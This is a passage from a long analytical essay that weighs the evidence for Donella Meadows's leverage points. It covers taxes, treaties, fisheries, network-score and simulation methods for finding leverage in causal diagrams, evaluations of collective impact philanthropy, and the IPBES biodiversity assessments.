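These results contradict the idea that taxes make little difference. But most of the evaluations measured the effect of introducing a carbon price, and far fewer measured the effect of raising one. Introducing a price also creates a new rule, a monitoring system and a balancing loop, which is why Meadows lists pollution taxes under number 8. The evidence therefore supports carbon pricing more clearly than it supports changing a number in an otherwise unchanged system.

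Cigarette taxes are a cleaner test, because governments have raised them many times without changing much else about how people buy tobacco. Economists compare countries or US states that raised taxes at different times. In rich countries, they typically find that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by about 4%. At that rate, tripling the price would cut smoking by about 36% (3^−0.4 ≈ 0.64). France roughly tripled its inflation-adjusted price between 1990 and 2005, and consumption fell by about half. A 1991 law that banned tobacco advertising and restricted smoking in public places may explain the difference. Attitudes may also explain some of the apparent effect of taxes, since a state where smoking is already unpopular can raise its tax more easily.

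A tax that prevents so many deaths is clearly worth having, but it isn't a small shift with a big effect. A 10% increase in price reduces smoking by 4%, and halving consumption through price alone would require a price more than five times as high. Cigarette taxes achieve a lot because governments can raise them substantially and repeatedly.

Both sides can find support in a broader study. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, covered about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They first looked for breaks, which are large, lasting falls in a sector's emissions compared with what other countries' data would predict, and then checked which policies governments had adopted or tightened around the same time. They matched 63 breaks to policies.

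That is about four breaks for every hundred policies, which is consistent with Meadows's view that most adjustments achieve little. The method can miss policies that work gradually, so the other policies didn't necessarily fail. But the successes don't suggest that deeper changes have larger effects. Most of the breaks followed a combination of policies. Bans on coal plants or on cars with combustion engines, which are rules, did not produce large breaks alone but did when governments combined them with taxes or other price incentives.

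### Where new rules did more than adjustments

The phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals is the best-known success of rules. In the late 1970s, the United States and a few other countries banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1980 the European Community capped its capacity to produce the main CFCs, but set the cap well above actual production. World production dipped, then climbed in the 1980s as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigerators and foams and as solvents.

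The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

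The acceleration happened partly because the treaty lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. Governments could therefore respond quickly as the science became clearer and substitutes improved. This is close to what Meadows means by a system's power to change its own structure, number 4 on her list.

The case is still hard to assign to a single depth. Moving the limit from 50% to zero changed a number within the same kind of rule. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, which gave firms a reason to switch early. The change was easier because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the replacements. But the history does show that production kept growing under partial bans and a loose cap until a binding worldwide limit stopped the growth.

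One treaty can't show how new rules usually perform, but fisheries provide many cases. Under a catch share system, each boat owner has a right to a fixed percentage of the total allowed catch, so nobody gains by racing to catch the fish first. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had adopted catch shares, and these were about half as likely as the others to have collapsed. The study defined a collapse as a catch below a tenth of the fishery's historical maximum.

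This is probably the most persuasive large comparison in favour of rules, but it has two weaknesses. Governments may have introduced catch shares in fisheries that were already well managed, although the team tried to correct for this by comparing similar fisheries. Catch shares also come with a limit on the total catch, which is a parameter, and many of the other fisheries had no such limit. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dividing up the catch from the effect of limiting it.

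### Why deep changes are hard to compare

Cases like the Montreal Protocol enter the literature because they succeeded. Comparing them with ordinary tax changes therefore sets the successes of one group against the average of another. Suppose campaigners make 100 attempts to change an industry's goals. Three succeed and cut pollution by 60% each, while the rest achieve nothing. Governments also change 100 pollution taxes, each of which cuts pollution by 5%. A historian who writes about the three successes will conclude that changing goals is twelve times as powerful as changing a tax. Averaged over all 100 attempts, though, changing goals cuts pollution by 1.8%, about a third of the effect of a tax change.

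If ten of the campaigns had succeeded, the average would have been 6% and the campaigns would have done better. So the answer depends on the success rate, which nobody records. A failed tax still leaves a law and a revenue figure, whereas a campaign that never persuades anyone may leave only a few leaflets. The well-known failures tend to be ones that got a long way first. The US constitutional ban on alcohol, for example, is famous because its supporters got it passed. Drinking fell sharply at first, then rose much of the way back, and the country repealed the ban after thirteen years.

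Deep changes are also rare, so there are few cases to compare. They take a long time, so many other things change before anyone can measure the result. And people often decide that a change was deep after seeing how much it did. A historian may describe a law that transforms an industry as a new paradigm, and a similar law that fails as a technical measure. Deep changes will then appear more powerful even if depth makes no difference.

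Hardly anyone randomises deep changes, but it is possible with rules. Since 1993, India's constitution has reserved a third of village council leadership posts for women, and some states choose the villages by lottery or by a rule that works like one. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 495 villages in West Bengal. Where the post had been reserved for a woman for two terms, the gap between teenage boys' and girls' aspirations was 32% smaller than in villages where it had never been reserved, and the gap in their education had disappeared. The study shows that a rule can have large effects, but not that rules have larger effects than shallower changes such as scholarships, because it didn't compare the two.

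### A study that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign changes at two depths within the same kind of system and give each the same budget. For example, researchers could randomly assign towns that want to use less water to four groups. The first group would raise the price of water by a fixed percentage. The second would let developers connect a new building only after saving as much water elsewhere in the town as the building will use. The third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. Researchers would measure water use per person for ten years, including in towns that abandon the policy halfway.

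The study would need a large but not unreasonable number of towns. If changes in water use have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across towns, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two groups requires about 16 × (10/5)² = 64 towns per group, or 256 towns for four groups.

Researchers can't assign new paradigms to countries by lottery, so the nearest substitute for testing changes to goals and paradigms is a register of attempts. Before each programme starts, foundations and governments would record its budget, the intended change, and what results they expect by when. People who don't know the outcome would classify the depth of the intended change. After fifteen years, researchers would calculate the average effect per euro at each depth, counting every failure as zero. Funders wouldn't choose programmes at random, so differences between funders could still distort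 the result, but the register would include the failures. If the average did not rise with depth, Meadows's ranking would be wrong as a guide to spending, even if the largest single successes were all changes of paradigm.

Comparing the towns could also test the Leuphana group's claim that shallow changes have limited effect because deep characteristics constrain them. Suppose the price rise and the building rule each cut water use by 5% on their own. If towns that adopted both cut it by 18%, the old rules had been limiting the effect of the price rise. If they cut it by 10%, the two effects add up, and a town that can adopt only one measure should pick whichever is easier to pass.

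## Can leverage points be found before anyone intervenes?

Experiments and registers show where leverage lies only after someone has intervened. A council that wants to reduce childhood obesity has to choose where to act first, and it often starts by drawing a diagram of the system. Analysts can then look for leverage points in the diagram in four ways. From least to most rigorous, they can discuss it, compute scores from its arrows, turn it into a simulation, or analyse which of its feedback loops drive the result.

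### Discussing a diagram

A causal loop diagram uses arrows to show which factors a group believes affect one another. A plus on an arrow means the two factors move in the same direction, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a diagram of childhood obesity that one community drew over four workshops. A working group of 12 people, including health and local government staff, did most of the drawing, and 49 others joined the last workshop. The diagram had 114 factors and 209 arrows.

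This method needs only a facilitator and people who know the problem. They look at the diagram together and argue about which factors matter most, and they may name causes that an outside expert would miss. But nobody can follow 209 arrows by eye, and the arrows don't show how strong or how fast each effect is.

The diagram also depends on who draws it. For *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries*, Zaleskiewicz, Kulis and colleagues (2026) ran 17 workshops on what leads people to eat proteins from sources such as insects and fungi. Three of the Polish workshops were made up mostly of clinical nutritionists, yet their diagrams were very different from one another. The diagrams from five countries contained no feedback loops, so nobody could use them to find a loop worth strengthening or slowing.

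### Scoring the factors

Many researchers now rank the factors with centrality scores, which they borrow from the study of social networks. The car dealer in *Thinking in Systems*, whose inventory swung up and down after sales rose, provides a small example. Five factors and seven arrows describe her business:

- Higher sales increase her orders, reduce the cars on the lot, and increase the shortfall, because she wants ten days' worth of sales in stock.
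- More cars on the lot reduce the shortfall.
- A larger shortfall increases her orders.
- A longer reaction time reduces the extra cars she orders each day to make up a shortfall.
- More orders put more cars on the lot.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a factor lies on the shortest path between two others. Orders, for instance, lie on the path from the shortfall to the cars on the lot. Closeness centrality measures how few steps it takes, on average, to get from a factor to the others.

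| Factor | Shortest paths that pass through it | Average steps to the factors it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 1 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 1.5 |
| Orders | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cars on the lot | 2 | 1.5 |
| Reaction time | 0 | 2 |

Orders have the highest betweenness, because they lie on the shortest paths between 3 of the 12 ordered pairs of other factors. Analysts divide 3 by 12 to get a score of 0.25, which they can compare across maps of different sizes. Sales have the highest closeness, which is the inverse of the average number of steps between a factor and the others. Researchers who use these scores assume that an effect weakens at each step, so they expect factors on short paths to have the most leverage.

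Reaction time scores worst on both measures, although Meadows's simulation showed that it was a leverage point. No arrow leads to it, so no path between other factors can pass through it, and its betweenness must be zero.

The same thing happened on the obesity diagram, where advertising and sponsorship of fast and processed food had the most outgoing arrows, seven, but no incoming ones, so its betweenness was zero. McGlashan and colleagues recognised that it might be powerful but thought the community might be unable to change it. "Kids with Healthy Weight" had the highest betweenness, followed by participation in sports. Because "Kids with Healthy Weight" is almost the outcome the community wanted, its high rank doesn't help a council decide what to do.

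Murphy and Jones (2018), in *Give me the place to stand*, brought such scores into systemic design, a field that combines design with systems thinking. They translated each score into advice. For example, high betweenness marks a bottleneck, and a high eigenvector score, which a factor gets by being connected to other high-scoring factors, marks something worth changing. They tried this on a map of 30 factors and 49 connections about teaching innovation in Newfoundland and Labrador schools. "Innovation education" had the highest eigenvector score, which they found intuitive because it was the core of the model.

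They checked whether the results made sense given their own experience. They suggested a stricter test, in which experts name the bottlenecks and researchers compare the answers with the scores. But if Forrester was right that experienced managers push levers the wrong way, agreement with experts wouldn't show that a factor has leverage either.

### Five drawings of the same system

Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, tested whether such rankings are reliable. They found 29 papers that used network analysis in this way, 22 of them from 2021 to 2023. Some of those papers used the scores to give policy advice on problems such as malaria and Alzheimer's disease.

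They started with a diagram of how people's idea of a normal body weight affects what they eat and how much they exercise, and how the resulting weights change that idea. They then drew four other versions, each of which a competent modeller could defend:

- One added intermediate steps, such as the energy people take in and use up.
- Another added those steps and the quantities needed to calculate them, such as age and height.
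- A third merged food and exercise into a single factor, healthy behaviour.
- The last removed a redundant factor, the gap between a person's body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height) and the BMI that person considers ideal.

The last version of the diagram would give the same simulation results as the original. In the original, food intake is a constant times the gap, which is BMI minus ideal BMI. The last version leaves out the gap as a separate variable, but food intake is still the same constant times the difference between BMI and ideal BMI.

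All five diagrams describe the same system, but the rankings shifted between them. In the original, the group's norm had higher betweenness than individual BMI, and adding the intermediate steps reversed that order. A health ministry using the original diagram might run a community-wide campaign, while one using the diagram with the added steps might help individuals change their diets.

Ignoring the direction of the arrows, as some researchers do, also changed the results. The directed and undirected versions of betweenness agreed on only two of the five rankings, and those of closeness agreed on none. Directed closeness was more consistent than the other measures. Among the factors that all five diagrams shared, it ranked the same one first in four of them, though Crielaard and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence.

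The ranking from the dealer's map is just as fragile. If she added storage costs to the map, which rise with the number of cars on the lot but affect nothing else on it, her inventory would behave exactly as before. But the addition would create four more paths through the cars on the lot and only two more through orders, so the cars would move into first place, with six paths to five for orders.

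These examples show that the rankings are unreliable, but not how often they are wrong. Crielaard's team tested versions of one small diagram and didn't simulate it to find which factor really had the most leverage. They also make a second, broader argument, identifying six conflicts between what the diagrams represent and the assumptions behind betweenness and closeness.

| In a causal loop diagram | In the scores |
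|---|---|
| Arrows run from cause to effect | The undirected versions let effects run both ways |
| Plus and minus signs show the direction of each effect | The signs make no difference |
| Effects spread along every path and can return to where they began | Effects take the shortest path |
| Factors range from cells to societies | Factors differ only in their position |
| One factor can be part of another, as a shop's special offers are part of the food market | Factors never overlap |
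| Several interventions can reinforce or cancel one another | People change one factor at a time |

The missing signs are probably the most serious problem for a reformer. A factor may reach everything else on the map and still be useless if raising it helps one outcome and harms another. The assumption about shortest paths is also a problem, because changes in a causal system behave more like a disease, which spreads wherever it can, than a parcel, which a courier sends by the quickest route.

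A ranking of factors will also miss most of the leverage points Meadows considered powerful. She put reinforcing loops, rules, goals and paradigms in the upper part of her list, and none of these is a single factor on a diagram.

### Scores as a first filter

Researchers still use the scores. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) mentions betweenness as one way to analyse a causal loop diagram. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues chose leverage points mainly by their eigenvector scores. Crielaard's team didn't test those scores and thought they might rest on less restrictive assumptions. But Zaleskiewicz's team also looked for high betweenness and closeness, so part of the criticism still applies.

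Their workshop maps omitted the outcome, how much alternative protein people eat, on the assumption that everything else affected it, so the scores can't show which factor affects it most. Consumers' knowledge came up as a leverage point in eight of the 17 maps, and social norms and advertising in seven each. The team considers such similarities more reliable than the differences between maps. But two weeks before each workshop, participants had received the same list of factors known to influence consumers, which may explain some of the agreement.

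A more modest use is to screen a large diagram for candidate leverage points. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, a 2026 proposal, combines a version of the eigenvector score with scores for how much each factor influences others and depends on them. Analysts then check which feedback loops each candidate belongs to and test it in a simulation. The proposal doesn't present a diagram alone as proof that a leverage point exists. Schoenenberger and Tanase likewise recommend their network method as a first screening tool.

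This is sensible as long as the filter doesn't discard the right answer. If analysts had kept only the dealer's three factors with the highest betweenness, they would never have simulated her reaction time. Analysts should therefore also keep factors that people can set directly, even if no arrow leads to them.

### Simulating the system

A simulation replaces a diagram's arrows with stocks, flows and equations, so analysts can change one thing and see what happens over time. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) points out that behaviour over time is extremely difficult to picture from a static diagram. The dealer's diagram shows that a longer reaction time reduces her orders, but only the simulation shows that it also makes her inventory swing less.

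To test for leverage, analysts run the model once as it is and again with one change, then compare the outcomes. They repeat this for every intervention they are considering, ideally with the same budget for each. They can also combine interventions, or include effects that depend on a third factor. For example, fewer cars might lead to more cycling only in a city that has safe cycle routes.

Simulation takes much more work than computing scores. A community group may not have anyone who can write the equations, and researchers usually have better data on individuals than on their surroundings. A model of obesity may include good measurements of what children eat but only a guess at how they respond to advertising. Crielaard and colleagues suggest asking experts to fill such gaps. This makes the simulation possible, but its results then depend on the experts' estimates.

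A simulation can also give precise results that are wrong. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) argues that confidence in a model requires confidence in its causal assumptions, and that modellers have paid too little attention to how to check them. A model may reproduce past obesity rates because two errors cancel out, then predict wrongly when a council changes one of the factors involved. Comparing the model with data its builders didn't use is a better test than matching past rates, and comparing it with the results of an intervention is better still.

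The dealer's case shows why analysts also need to vary their assumptions. Her faster reaction made the swings worse because cars took five days to arrive. If the factory delivered at once, she would never overshoot, and reacting faster would refill the lot sooner. An analyst who got the delivery time wrong could correctly identify her reaction time as a leverage point and still advise her to change it in the wrong direction.

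### Finding the dominant loop

A simulation can show that a change works, but the reason can be hard to see in a model with hundreds of loops. According to *Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, 2020), modellers usually look for the reason by hand, changing parameters and rerunning the model, or cutting a loop to see whether the behaviour disappears. This takes years of practice, and modellers who do it badly can reach the wrong conclusion.

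Eigenvalue methods break a model's behaviour into basic patterns, such as growth, decay and oscillation, and calculate how much each pattern would change if a particular link or loop became stronger. Analysts can use these methods to look for leverage points directly, by calculating how parameters affect the patterns in the stocks they care about.

The mathematics requires a smooth model that analysts can approximate with straight lines. When the researcher Rogelio Oliva analysed his own model of service quality, he had to replace its "if–then" rules and its minimum and maximum limits with smooth approximations, which noticeably changed the model's behaviour. Many real policies have such limits, for example a quota or an income threshold.

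Schoenberg's own method, also called Loops that Matter, works on the original model while it runs. It gives each link a score for how much it contributes to a change, then multiplies the scores around each loop. A loop's share of the total is:

relative loop score = loop score ÷ sum of the sizes of all loop scores

Meadows's model of an economy's machines shows how this works. Suppose there are 300 machines and firms add 20 a year. Machines last twenty years, so 15 wear out each year, leaving a net gain of 5. Dividing each flow by the net gain gives the investment loop a score of 20/5 = 4 and the wear loop a score of −15/5 = −3. Ignoring signs, investment makes up 4/7 of the total, or 57%. Because this is more than half, investment dominates and the stock grows. If machines lasted ten years, 30 would wear out each year and investment's share would fall to 40%.

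If machines lasted fifty years, investment's share would be 77%, and shortening their life to forty-five years would reduce it only to 75%. A share near 50% is therefore a useful sign of leverage in this model, because the two loops then nearly balance. Leverage depends on the state of the system, as it did in the two fisheries, and analysts can use these scores to track that state as a simulation runs.

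Schoenberg and Eberlein (2020), in *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis*, describe how they built the method into commercial modelling software, which can simplify a large model to its most important loops. For a company model that Forrester published in 1968, one simplified diagram kept half the variables and accounted for 96.3% of the behaviour, by the method's own measure.

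Schoenberg developed the method, so his comparisons with its rivals need independent checks. He acknowledges that its main limitation is that it explains only the simulation run being analysed. He thinks eigenvalue methods can reveal more, because they also cover behaviour the model might show from a different starting point. The number of loops is a problem for any such method. If ten stocks all affect one another directly, they form more than a million loops, so the software has to search for the strongest and may miss some.

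A dominant loop is also not necessarily a leverage point. Investment may drive an economy's growth even though no minister can change investment much. Analysts still have to choose a change that someone could make and run the model again with it.

### Looking for change that is already under way

Anna Birney, who runs the School of System Change at the charity Forum for the Future, looks for places where a system is already starting to change and extra effort could help something new emerge. Birney (2021), in *How do we know where there is potential to intervene*, calls this "potential" and doubts that people should search for one exact point. She distinguishes four levels and suggests signs to look for at each.

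| Level | Signs of potential |
|---|---|
| Structures and flows | People are about to rebuild something physical, or important information is missing |
| Relationships and ways of organising | New forms of organisation are appearing, or powerful people are willing to share power |
| Goals of the whole system | Separate groups and their funders are starting to work towards the same goal |
| Paradigms | People are questioning assumptions and telling new stories about the system |

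Her main example is Oneless, a project to stop single-use plastic water bottles from London reaching the ocean. The team mapped the system and decided that its purpose was to keep Londoners hydrated, so they focused on an alternative to bottled water rather than on recycling. They worked on public fountains, the city government's policy, retailers' supply chains and people's habits at the same time.

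Birney writes that the purpose of such an analysis is often "not really to find the precise leverage point" but to find where those involved can create change together. This approach addresses a weakness of every computed score, because a factor with high leverage is useless to people who can't or won't act on it. The approach also requires no data or equations.

But her signs show where people are ready for change without measuring how much the change would achieve. A city may be enthusiastic about fountains even if better recycling would keep more plastic out of the sea. To compare the two, someone would have to estimate how many bottles each would stop. Birney acknowledges that her framework comes mainly from practical experience and may sound too certain. It is most useful for choosing among interventions whose effects someone has estimated in another way.

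### What a sound search requires

The search has to begin with a stated outcome. "Improving the food system" could mean healthier children, cheaper food or higher incomes for farmers, and each may have different leverage points. If a council instead wants to reduce the obesity rate among ten-year-olds from 20% to 17% within five years, analysts can compare interventions by how many percentage points each would take off that rate.

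Next, they need a model that has passed a test it could have failed. They might build it with data up to 2019 and check whether it predicts obesity rates for the next five years. Agreement among everyone in the workshop on a diagram isn't a test of this kind.

The analysts should then vary the assumptions they are least sure of. Suppose cheaper sports clubs reduce obesity by 1 to 2 points in every run of the model, while removing junk food advertising reduces it by 4 points if children respond strongly to advertisements and by nothing if they don't. They can't yet say which has more leverage. The council's best first step may be to take down the advertisements around a few schools and measure what children buy.

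Finally, the analysts have to check whether an intervention would move the system in the right direction. The obesity diagram that McGlashan's team studied contains a reinforcing loop in which children who feel good about their bodies play more sport, which keeps their weight healthy and helps them feel good about their bodies. A campaign about weight that encourages children to join a team would benefit them through this loop. But if the campaign makes them ashamed of how they look, they may drop out of sport and gain weight, and a larger campaign would do more harm.

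## Has the framework changed what funders and public bodies do?

Foundations, governments and health departments have taken up ideas from Meadows's list, usually in a simpler form. As a result, they may describe their work in new words, choose different actions, or get better results. The change in wording is easy to check because it appears in documents. Checking whether the list changed actions or results requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

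| Who took up the ideas | New vocabulary | Different actions | Better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, mostly in North America | Clear evidence | A few cases, told by people close to the work | Some for local partnerships, none for the framework itself |
| Governments in the UN biodiversity convention | Clear evidence | New targets, but little sign that the framework led to them | None so far |
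| Local public health teams | Some evidence | Little evidence | One trial of a related approach, whose gains did not last |

### Six conditions for foundations

In *The Water of Systems Change*, Kania, Kramer and Senge (2018) adapted Meadows's ideas for funders. The paper, published by FSG, a firm that advises foundations, describes systems change as shifting the conditions that hold a problem in place. It names six such conditions on three levels. The examples in the table are for an imagined city where many people are homeless.

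| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Policies | Rules exclude people with a criminal record from public housing |
| Explicit | Practices | Every charity assesses the same person separately |
| Explicit | Resource flows | Most money goes to night shelters, little to permanent homes |
| Semi-explicit | Relationships and connections | Housing officials never talk to health officials |
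| Semi-explicit | Power dynamics | Homeless people have no say in the city's plan |
| Implicit | Mental models | Voters think homelessness is a personal failing |

Like Meadows, Kania and colleagues put people's assumptions at the deepest level and warn that changes elsewhere may not last. They also treat power as a separate condition, though it has no heading of its own among her twelve. But they leave out buffers, delays and feedback loops, so their six conditions don't cover the reaction time of the car dealer in *Thinking in Systems*. They put rules and information on the most visible level, whereas the Leuphana group counts both as deep. A foundation that pays for a campaign to change a housing law is therefore working at a deep point in the Leuphana group's scheme but on the surface in Kania and colleagues'.

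*The Water of Systems Change* claims that unless funders work on mental models, other changes will "at best, be temporary or incomplete". A footnote qualifies this, saying that mental models are not necessarily "more causative" than the other conditions, and that the only reliable way to know they have shifted is to see the other conditions change. This makes the claim hard to test, because a funder can conclude that mental models had changed if a policy survives, and that they hadn't if a new government repeals it. Surveying opinion before it is known whether the policy will survive would avoid this circular reasoning.

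The paper's main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans. Kania and colleagues thought its achievements were at risk because its supporters had not persuaded enough people that the uninsured deserve care. The law was still in force eight years later, although Congress had cut some of the spending behind it. Polls suggest that policy can also change beliefs. For several years more Americans disliked the law than liked it, but that reversed in 2017, after millions had gained coverage and Congress had tried to take it away.

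Another of their examples, same-sex marriage in the United States, fits the claim less well than they suggest. Activists first argued that same-sex couples should have equal rights, but didn't persuade enough people. They did better when they argued that two people in love should be able to marry. Most people already believed that, so they succeeded by appealing to an existing mental model.

### Did foundations act differently?

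The vocabulary spread quickly. *The Six Conditions of Systems Change* (2019), from the philanthropic fund New Profit, records the fund's online discussion with FSG seven months after the paper appeared. In Collective Impact Forum's *The Water of Systems Change Action Learning Exercise*, a planning exercise, participants use the six conditions to assess the problem they work on and then their own organisation. Other funders produced their own guides. The Omidyar Group's *Systems Practice* workbook, for example, shows teams how to map feedback loops and look for leverage in the map.

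Evidence that such tools changed what anyone did is harder to find. The best example in Kania and colleagues' paper comes from the *Systems Grantmaking Resource Guide*, by two American organisations that advise nonprofits and funders. One funder was worried about how poor diet affected children's education, so it worked with its grantees to map who held power over the issue. The map led to a campaign that pressed the school board to change its lunch supplier, and thousands of children got more nutritious lunches. But parents might have thought of lobbying the school board without a map, and better lunches don't by themselves show that the children's education improved.

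A case from Los Angeles involved far more money. The city controlled housing, the county controlled social services, and each blamed the other for the growing number of homeless people. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation brought together staff from both who had never spoken to each other. The city then agreed to issue a $1.2 billion bond for 10,000 homes, and the county backed a sales tax to raise $355 million a year for services. If the foundation's account is right, a few introductions led to public funding far larger than its own grants, which closely fits Meadows's definition of leverage.

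The outcome was disappointing, as the annual count of homeless people in Los Angeles County rose from about 47,000 in 2016 to about 75,000 in 2023. Rents were rising, and many people did move into homes, so the count might have been higher without the money. The framework describes this success but did not cause it, because the city and county made their plan before Kania and colleagues published the six conditions.

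### What the evaluations found

Researchers have mostly evaluated "collective impact", an older approach that many of the same foundations support. Kania and Kramer proposed it in 2011. Organisations from different sectors agree on a common agenda, measure progress in the same way, coordinate their work, keep in close contact, and rely on a central staff called the backbone. Evaluations of collective impact can show whether this kind of systems-change funding works, but they don't test Meadows's ranking or the six conditions.

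The largest study is by Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues (2018), in *When Collective Impact Has an Impact*. They received more than 200 nominations, many of them self-nominations, and studied 25 initiatives in the United States and Canada that had run for more than three years. For each, they interviewed two people and read its documents. Twenty of the 25 could show an improvement in the population or environment they were trying to help, such as a higher graduation rate.

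The team then visited eight of the sites and used process tracing, which sets out each step by which an initiative might have caused a change and tests that account against rival explanations. They concluded that collective impact had "undoubtedly contributed" in all eight. In three, they found no plausible rival explanation for the full change. In the other five, they judged the initiative necessary but not sufficient.

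That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team chose the eight partly for having a verified improvement and a plausible link to it. Most of the evidence also came from insiders, and the team didn't compare the eight with places that worked in other ways. In one Massachusetts coalition, state and national trends accounted for about 80% of the variation in young people's reported reduction in substance use.

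Milwaukee, one of the three strongest cases, shows why local results need to be compared with national trends. The birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17 fell from 52 to 18 per 1,000 between 2006 and 2015. (The study gives these figures as percentages, which must be a mistake.) The national rate fell by a little over half in the same years, which would have taken Milwaukee's to about 24. Local efforts of every kind would then account for about 6 points of the 34-point drop, which is still a real achievement but a much smaller one.

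The study also recorded how the initiatives had changed local institutions. Nearly all (96%) had added or expanded services, 76% had improved practices, and 60% had helped bring about a new or revised policy. All three kinds of change belong to the explicit level of the six conditions. Many initiatives also changed how people saw an issue. The study treated this as an early step towards institutional change, whereas Kania and colleagues treat it as the deepest change.

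Other evaluations are no more conclusive. *Building Impact A Closer Look at Local* (Riehl, Henig and colleagues, 2019) compared eight education initiatives, using more than 290 interviews and observations, and found that the initiatives "show promise" and have been a calming force in their cities. *Evaluating Collective Impact Initiatives*, a review of 18 studies, found that most examined how an initiative had worked, using data from a single point in time, which can't show whether anything improved.

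### The critics and the funders' reply

Critics of collective impact say that it repackages old ideas, works from the top down, and attracts more money than the evidence justifies. The first complaint has some support. According to the Wallace Foundation's *Building Impact Executive Summary* (2023), 58 of the 100 largest US cities had cross-sector partnerships to improve education, and many predated the wave of interest in collective impact. Such a partnership can adopt the term, and win a grant for it, without changing what it does.

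Supporters of collective impact have responded to some of this. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact* describes how they published guidance on fairness and community involvement in 2016, then commissioned the study of 25 sites. Six foundations paid for the study through FSG, under a contract that left the methods to the researchers. The researchers acknowledged the study's limits and wrote that they did not seek evidence of causation. One sponsor, the Aspen Institute Forum for Community Solutions, claimed causation anyway in the headline of its announcement, *Collective Impact Produces Real Changes in the Lives of Real People*.

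The funders' side replies to the attribution problem that many programmes operate in a city at once, so evaluators should ask whether an initiative contributed instead of trying to isolate its effect. Stachowiak and colleagues add that contributing alongside others is just as valuable as being the only cause. This is a reasonable description of how cities change, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between a partnership and a tutoring programme, because the foundation needs to estimate how much each would achieve.

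Researchers can also isolate the effect of a local partnership. Communities That Care, the prevention programme that gave the Massachusetts coalition its name, helps a town form a coalition, find out what puts its teenagers at risk, and choose programmes that have already worked elsewhere. From 2003, researchers tested it in 24 towns in seven US states, half of them chosen at random to use the programme. By the age of about 14, children in the towns that used it were roughly a third less likely to have started drinking or smoking. The trial supports coalitions that choose proven programmes, but it did not test whether coalitions should try to change mental models.

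Funders could test the vocabulary even more cheaply. A foundation could invite 200 applicants to plan a project, with a randomly chosen half doing the six-conditions exercise first. Reviewers who didn't know which group each applicant was in would then compare the proposed actions. If the plans differed only in their wording, the critics would be right.

### Governments and the leverage points for nature

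The most official use of Meadows's term is in the 2019 Global Assessment from IPBES, a body of about 150 governments that commissions scientific assessments of nature. The assessment named eight leverage points, or places to act, including people's ideas of a good life, total consumption, inequality and technology. It also named five "levers", or means of acting: incentives, coordination between sectors, pre-emptive action, adaptive decision-making and environmental law. Twenty-two experts from 14 countries drew up the lists and revised them through literature reviews and three rounds of outside comment. Governments approved both lists as part of the assessment's summary.

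The experts started from Meadows's leverage points but deliberately dropped her ranking. They thought each of their own points was necessary, so ranking them was neither possible nor needed. They also found that her categories fit a system with one purpose better than a world in which people pursue competing purposes. On values, they reached much the same conclusion as the campaigners for same-sex marriage. Many people already feel responsible for nature, and new rules and infrastructure could let them act on that feeling without changing their beliefs.

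They acknowledged that governments widely endorse coordination, pre-emptive action and adaptive decision-making but rarely carry them out. Their success stories also predate their list of levers. Namibia's reform, which helped inspire confidence in the levers, gave rural communities rights over wildlife in 1996, and the number of community conservancies grew from 4 in 1998 to 86 in 2019.

A second assessment followed in December 2024 at the request of the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity. IPBES's *Planet in Peril* (2024) defines transformative change as a shift in views, structures and practices across a whole system. Change may start in any of the three, according to *The thematic assessment report on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss* (IPBES, 2025).

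The assessment draws on close to 400 case studies. Initiatives that tackled more of the underlying causes of nature's decline had better results, as did those in which different kinds of people worked together. This fits the argument for linking changes at several depths, but funding could also explain this pattern, since a well-funded initiative can both tackle more causes and achieve more. The experts also assessed more than 850 visions of a sustainable world and found that most would not change the status quo.

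After the first assessment, in 2019, governments set new goals in the 2022 Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. The convention's executive secretary has said that the assessment was part of the framework's scientific basis. One target is to cut subsidies that harm nature by at least $500 billion a year. This is the clearest candidate for an action inspired by the leverage points, because the experts had put subsidy reform under their first lever. But the assessment didn't introduce the idea, since governments had already promised in 2010 to eliminate or reform harmful subsidies by 2020. In 1997, Meadows had also recommended removing perverse subsidies to strengthen the balancing loops of a market.

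Governments reviewed their progress at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* reports that almost 90% of the convention's members had set national targets, but that fewer than half of the targets they had assessed were on track. The world was on course to meet only one of the 23 global targets, or none according to Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* cites an estimate that subsidies that can harm nature still total about $2.4 trillion a year.

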